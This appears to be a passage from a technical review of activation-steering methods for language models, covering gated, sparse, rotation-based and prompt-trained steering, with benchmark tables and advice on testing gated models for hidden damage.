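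CAST's gate is either open or closed. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a gate that can take any value from 0 to 1 and changes from token to token. The method, DSAS, trains a linear classifier at each layer to tell toxic sentences from neutral ones. The classifier's probability for a token sets how much of the push that token receives, so a token with a probability of 0.9 gets 90% of it.

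The training set had only 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences. With thousands of activations per token, a classifier could separate so few examples by chance, so the researchers first compressed the activations to five numbers.

To compare the methods, they set each one to the strength that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity on Wikipedia text by more than 5% or lowering MMLU accuracy by more than 3% of its original value. The table shows the toxicity that remained.

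| Method | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| CAA | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| CAST | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| CAA with DSAS | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |

DSAS reduced toxicity further on all three models, while CAST did worse than ungated CAA on Gemma. At these settings, MMLU accuracy was almost the same with and without DSAS. The gate let the researchers steer toxic text more strongly with about the same loss of performance elsewhere.

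### Steering fewer tokens

Steering every token of an answer may be unnecessary, because each new token also depends on the text so far. Once an answer has begun to recommend caution, the model will often continue that way without further steering. *A Coin Flip Per Token* tests this by steering each token with probability p, using a vector that combines ten sparse-autoencoder features.

When the study used this method to reduce toxicity in Gemma 2 2B, perplexity and repetition both rose with the share of tokens steered. Steering a smaller share preserved more of the effect for some targets than for others. The table shows how much steering lowered a classifier's toxicity score or raised its fear score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

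| Probability of steering a token | Fall in toxicity | Rise in fear |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.122 | 0.012 |
| 0.3 | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| 0.5 | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| 0.7 | 0.252 | 0.165 |
| 0.9 | 0.263 | 0.251 |

Steering half the tokens achieved 90% of the toxicity reduction at p = 0.9, but only 43% of the increase in fear. Steering toward a value may be more like increasing fear, since it usually has to add something to the answer.

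The best strength rose as the share of steered tokens fell, so sparse steering may be no better than steering every token more weakly. If damage at each token grows with the square of the strength, as in Wolf and colleagues' theory, steering half the tokens at strength 2 does an average of 0.5 · 2² = 2 units of damage per token. Steering every token at strength 1 gives the same total push but does only 1 unit of damage per token. Sparse steering could still be better if the model recovers during the unsteered tokens. The study's fluency curves can't show which approach is better because they keep the strength fixed.

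All the main experiments also restored the activations to their original length, capped movement along the steering vector, and penalised repeated tokens during decoding. In a separate test, these three safeguards cut perplexity from about 82 to 30 and repetition by about two-thirds. Some of the drop in repetition comes directly from the penalty on repeated tokens. The reported results don't include the degree of control, which the cap may have reduced.

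### Setting the angle and the length separately

Adding a vector to the activations changes both their direction and their length. To separate the two effects, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, write the steered activations as:

h′ = β·r·(γ·v + √(1 − γ²)·u)

Here r is the original length of the activations, v is the steering vector scaled to length one, and u is the direction of the part of the activations perpendicular to v. The operator chooses γ, the cosine similarity between the steered activations and v, and β, the factor by which the activations' length changes. When β = 1, the activations rotate without changing length.

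In the hypothetical example below, the activations start with length 10 and at right angles to the steering vector. Each method raises their cosine similarity with that vector to 0.7.

| Method | Total length | Length along v | Length of everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Rotate and keep the length (β = 1) | 10 | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| Rotate and lengthen (β = 1.2) | 12 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
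| Add the vector | 14.0 | 9.8 | 10 |

Keeping the length fixed shrinks everything else by 29%, including whatever the model had stored about grammar and the user's question. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest a similar explanation for their results but didn't test it directly.

Researchers steered seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters toward or away from truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Classifiers given only the direction of the activations detected these concepts about as well as classifiers given the full activations, while those given only the length did little better than chance. The length still affected fluency. At the strongest steering setting (γ = 0.7), raising β, which controls the length, from 1 to 1.2 cut perplexity on ordinary text by a factor of about 1.8. Scores on the steered tasks varied by only about 2.5 points across the values of β.

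The highest β tested was 1.2, so the best value may be higher. The paper steers a single layer in each model and gives no rule for choosing β elsewhere.

Restoring the original length after adding a fixed vector made little difference in their tests. If the same holds for *A Coin Flip Per Token*, which used this as one of three safeguards, the improvement probably came mainly from the other two.

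### Protecting the directions the model uses most

The Gram-matrix correction protects only the values that the operator has listed. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, try to protect everything else by estimating which directions the model uses heavily. They define the damage from a push as:

damage = average of (x · (h′ − h))²

The average is over the activations x that the model produces on a sample of text. Movement along a direction in which these activations are usually large receives a large penalty.

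Suppose two pushes reach the same cosine similarity with the steering vector. The first also moves the activations 1 unit along a direction whose average squared activation is 9, so it does 1² · 9 = 9 units of damage. The second moves them 1.5 units along a direction whose average squared activation is 1, so it does 1.5² · 1 = 2.25 units of damage. The second push is better even though it moves the activations further.

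The COAST method first rotates the activations toward the steering vector until they reach the required cosine similarity. It then adjusts them in small steps that reduce the damage while keeping that similarity and the activations' length fixed. This slowed generation by 0.9% to 4.0%.

At equal success in changing refusal behaviour, COAST had up to 20% higher benchmark accuracy than adding a vector. But plain rotation, COAST's first step, did almost as well alone. Averaged over a range of strengths, its accuracy was within half a point of COAST's on all four models. COAST's success rate was 0.2 to 2.1 points higher than rotation's on three models and 0.7 points lower on the fourth. Each benchmark had only 100 questions, so the weighting may have made no real difference to accuracy.

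The damage score may be more useful as a warning. On Qwen2.5 14B, its correlation with accuracy was below −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. Steering strength alone could explain most of that correlation, since any measure that increases with strength will rise as accuracy falls. An operator can still use the score to rule out settings before running a full benchmark.

Rotation at a fixed length looks better in Nguyen and colleagues' study than in Aparin and Gaintseva's. One likely reason is that the studies compared it with different forms of vector addition. Nguyen and colleagues compared COAST with a vector added at one strength, while the addition that beat rotation in Aparin and Gaintseva's study used a different strength for each token.

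### Learning the push from a prompt

Averaged vectors are easy to build, but nothing in the averaging checks whether they steer well. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, train a vector to reproduce what a successful prompt does inside the model:

1. Generate answers with a steering prompt, and keep those that a judge model finds coherent and on target.
2. Run the model on each answer twice, once with the steering prompt and once without it.
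3. Subtract the second set of activations from the first. The difference at each token is the push that the prompt supplied.
4. Train a vector, and a formula for its strength, to reproduce these differences.

The prompt pushed some tokens hard and barely affected others, which a vector with one fixed strength can't imitate. Heyman and Vandeputte therefore calculate the strength from each token's activations:

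h′ = h + α·max(0, w·h + b)·v

Training sets v, w and b, but the operator chooses the overall strength α. If w·h + b is negative, the method does not steer that token.

They tested the method on three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted each method until its answers were as coherent as the prompted ones. The table shows the average trait score out of 100 at that level of coherence.

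| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Trained vector with token strengths, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained vectors, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained vectors with token strengths, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

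When only one layer was steered, training the vector and varying its strength from token to token both helped. Steering every layer helped even more, and varying the strength by token then made little consistent difference. A-PSR, which does both, was the strongest activation method in Yang and colleagues' SteerScope comparison.

Prompts remained better for some detailed instructions. On a test of formatting rules, Gemma 2 9B followed 71.9% of the rules with the best of the trained methods and 85.7% with a prompt. Some rules contain a number, such as how many sections to write, and a single vector for each type of rule can't convey that number.

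A vector that imitates a prompt may also copy the prompt's side effects. If a prompt that promotes security also makes the model more conformist, the training differences will include that shift. An operator could have the judge in step 1 reject answers in which other values have shifted too much.

### Testing where the gate opens

As with ConVA, a gate can hide the damage from steering on a benchmark that rarely opens it. If the gate is either open or closed, the measured loss is:

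measured loss = share of questions that open the gate × average loss on those questions

In the invented example below, a model steered toward security loses 30 points of accuracy whenever its gate is open.

| Questions | Gate open | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU as a whole | 3% | 0.9 points |
| Medical ethics | 60% | 18 points |
| Tenancy and employment law | 85% | 25.5 points |

The MMLU result would pass a 3-point limit. But the gate is likely to open when a tenant asks how much notice her landlord must give, or when a nurse asks whether doctors may give a blood transfusion to a conscious adult who understands the risks and refuses it, and both need the correct answer. English law doesn't allow the transfusion, but a model steered toward security might say that it does because that sounds safer.

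The main tests of DSAS have this gap because they measure damage on Wikipedia text and MMLU questions, which the gate is supposed to leave alone. In an example from the same paper, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues steered a model away from bananas, using CAA with DSAS at double strength. Given the opening of a fairy tale, the model continued the story, whereas with CAA alone it switched to computer programming. When a sentence about a monkey eating bananas opened the gate, the model avoided bananas but wrote that the monkey lived in a text file. One example can't show how often this happens, but neither the Wikipedia test nor MMLU would have detected it.

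To test a gated model properly, an operator needs several hundred questions that have factual answers and involve the value:

1. Record whether the gate opens on each question. For a gradual gate like DSAS, record its average value.
2. Compare the steered and unsteered models' accuracy on the questions that open it.
3. Count how often the gate stays shut on questions that involve the value, since the model gets no steering there.
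4. Run the general benchmark again with the gate forced open, to see the damage it normally hides.

The third check may matter more for values than for narrow topics. Lee and colleagues built gates for several subjects, including legal opinions and health advice, and used them to make a model refuse everything outside one subject. This worked less well for legal opinions than for hate speech, because legal questions have more in common with other subjects. A value such as security comes up in questions about money, work, health and travel, so its boundary is probably even harder to detect.

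Sparse steering can make test results misleading in a similar way. If the operator steers 30% of generated tokens and scores MMLU from a single letter, about 70% of the answers are not steered. Scoring full written answers avoids this problem.

### An order for trying the remedies

The gate comes last in the order below because ordinary benchmarks reveal much less about the steering once a gate is in place. An operator whose only problem is damage to unrelated tasks can go straight to the gate.

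| Step | Remedy | Sign that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steer fewer tokens | Less repetition and better fluency than when steering every token more weakly, at equal control |
| 2 | Set the angle, then try lengths from 1 to 1.2 times the original | Perplexity falls and control stays the same |
| 3 | Train the vector on successful prompted answers | More control at the same fluency and relevance, with no extra spillover |
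| 4 | Weight the push against heavily used directions | Unrelated abilities recover more than with plain rotation |
| 5 | Add a gate | Unrelated tasks return to the unsteered score, and the loss on questions that open the gate stays within the limit |

Step 3 takes the most work but has the strongest evidence of a large gain. Step 4 has the weakest evidence, so it is worth trying only if the first three steps still leave the model's abilities or other values degraded.

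The operator should change one thing at a time and repeat the strength sweep after each change. A remedy that makes no measurable difference at the same level of control is better left out, because each extra component needs new settings whenever the operator switches to another model.
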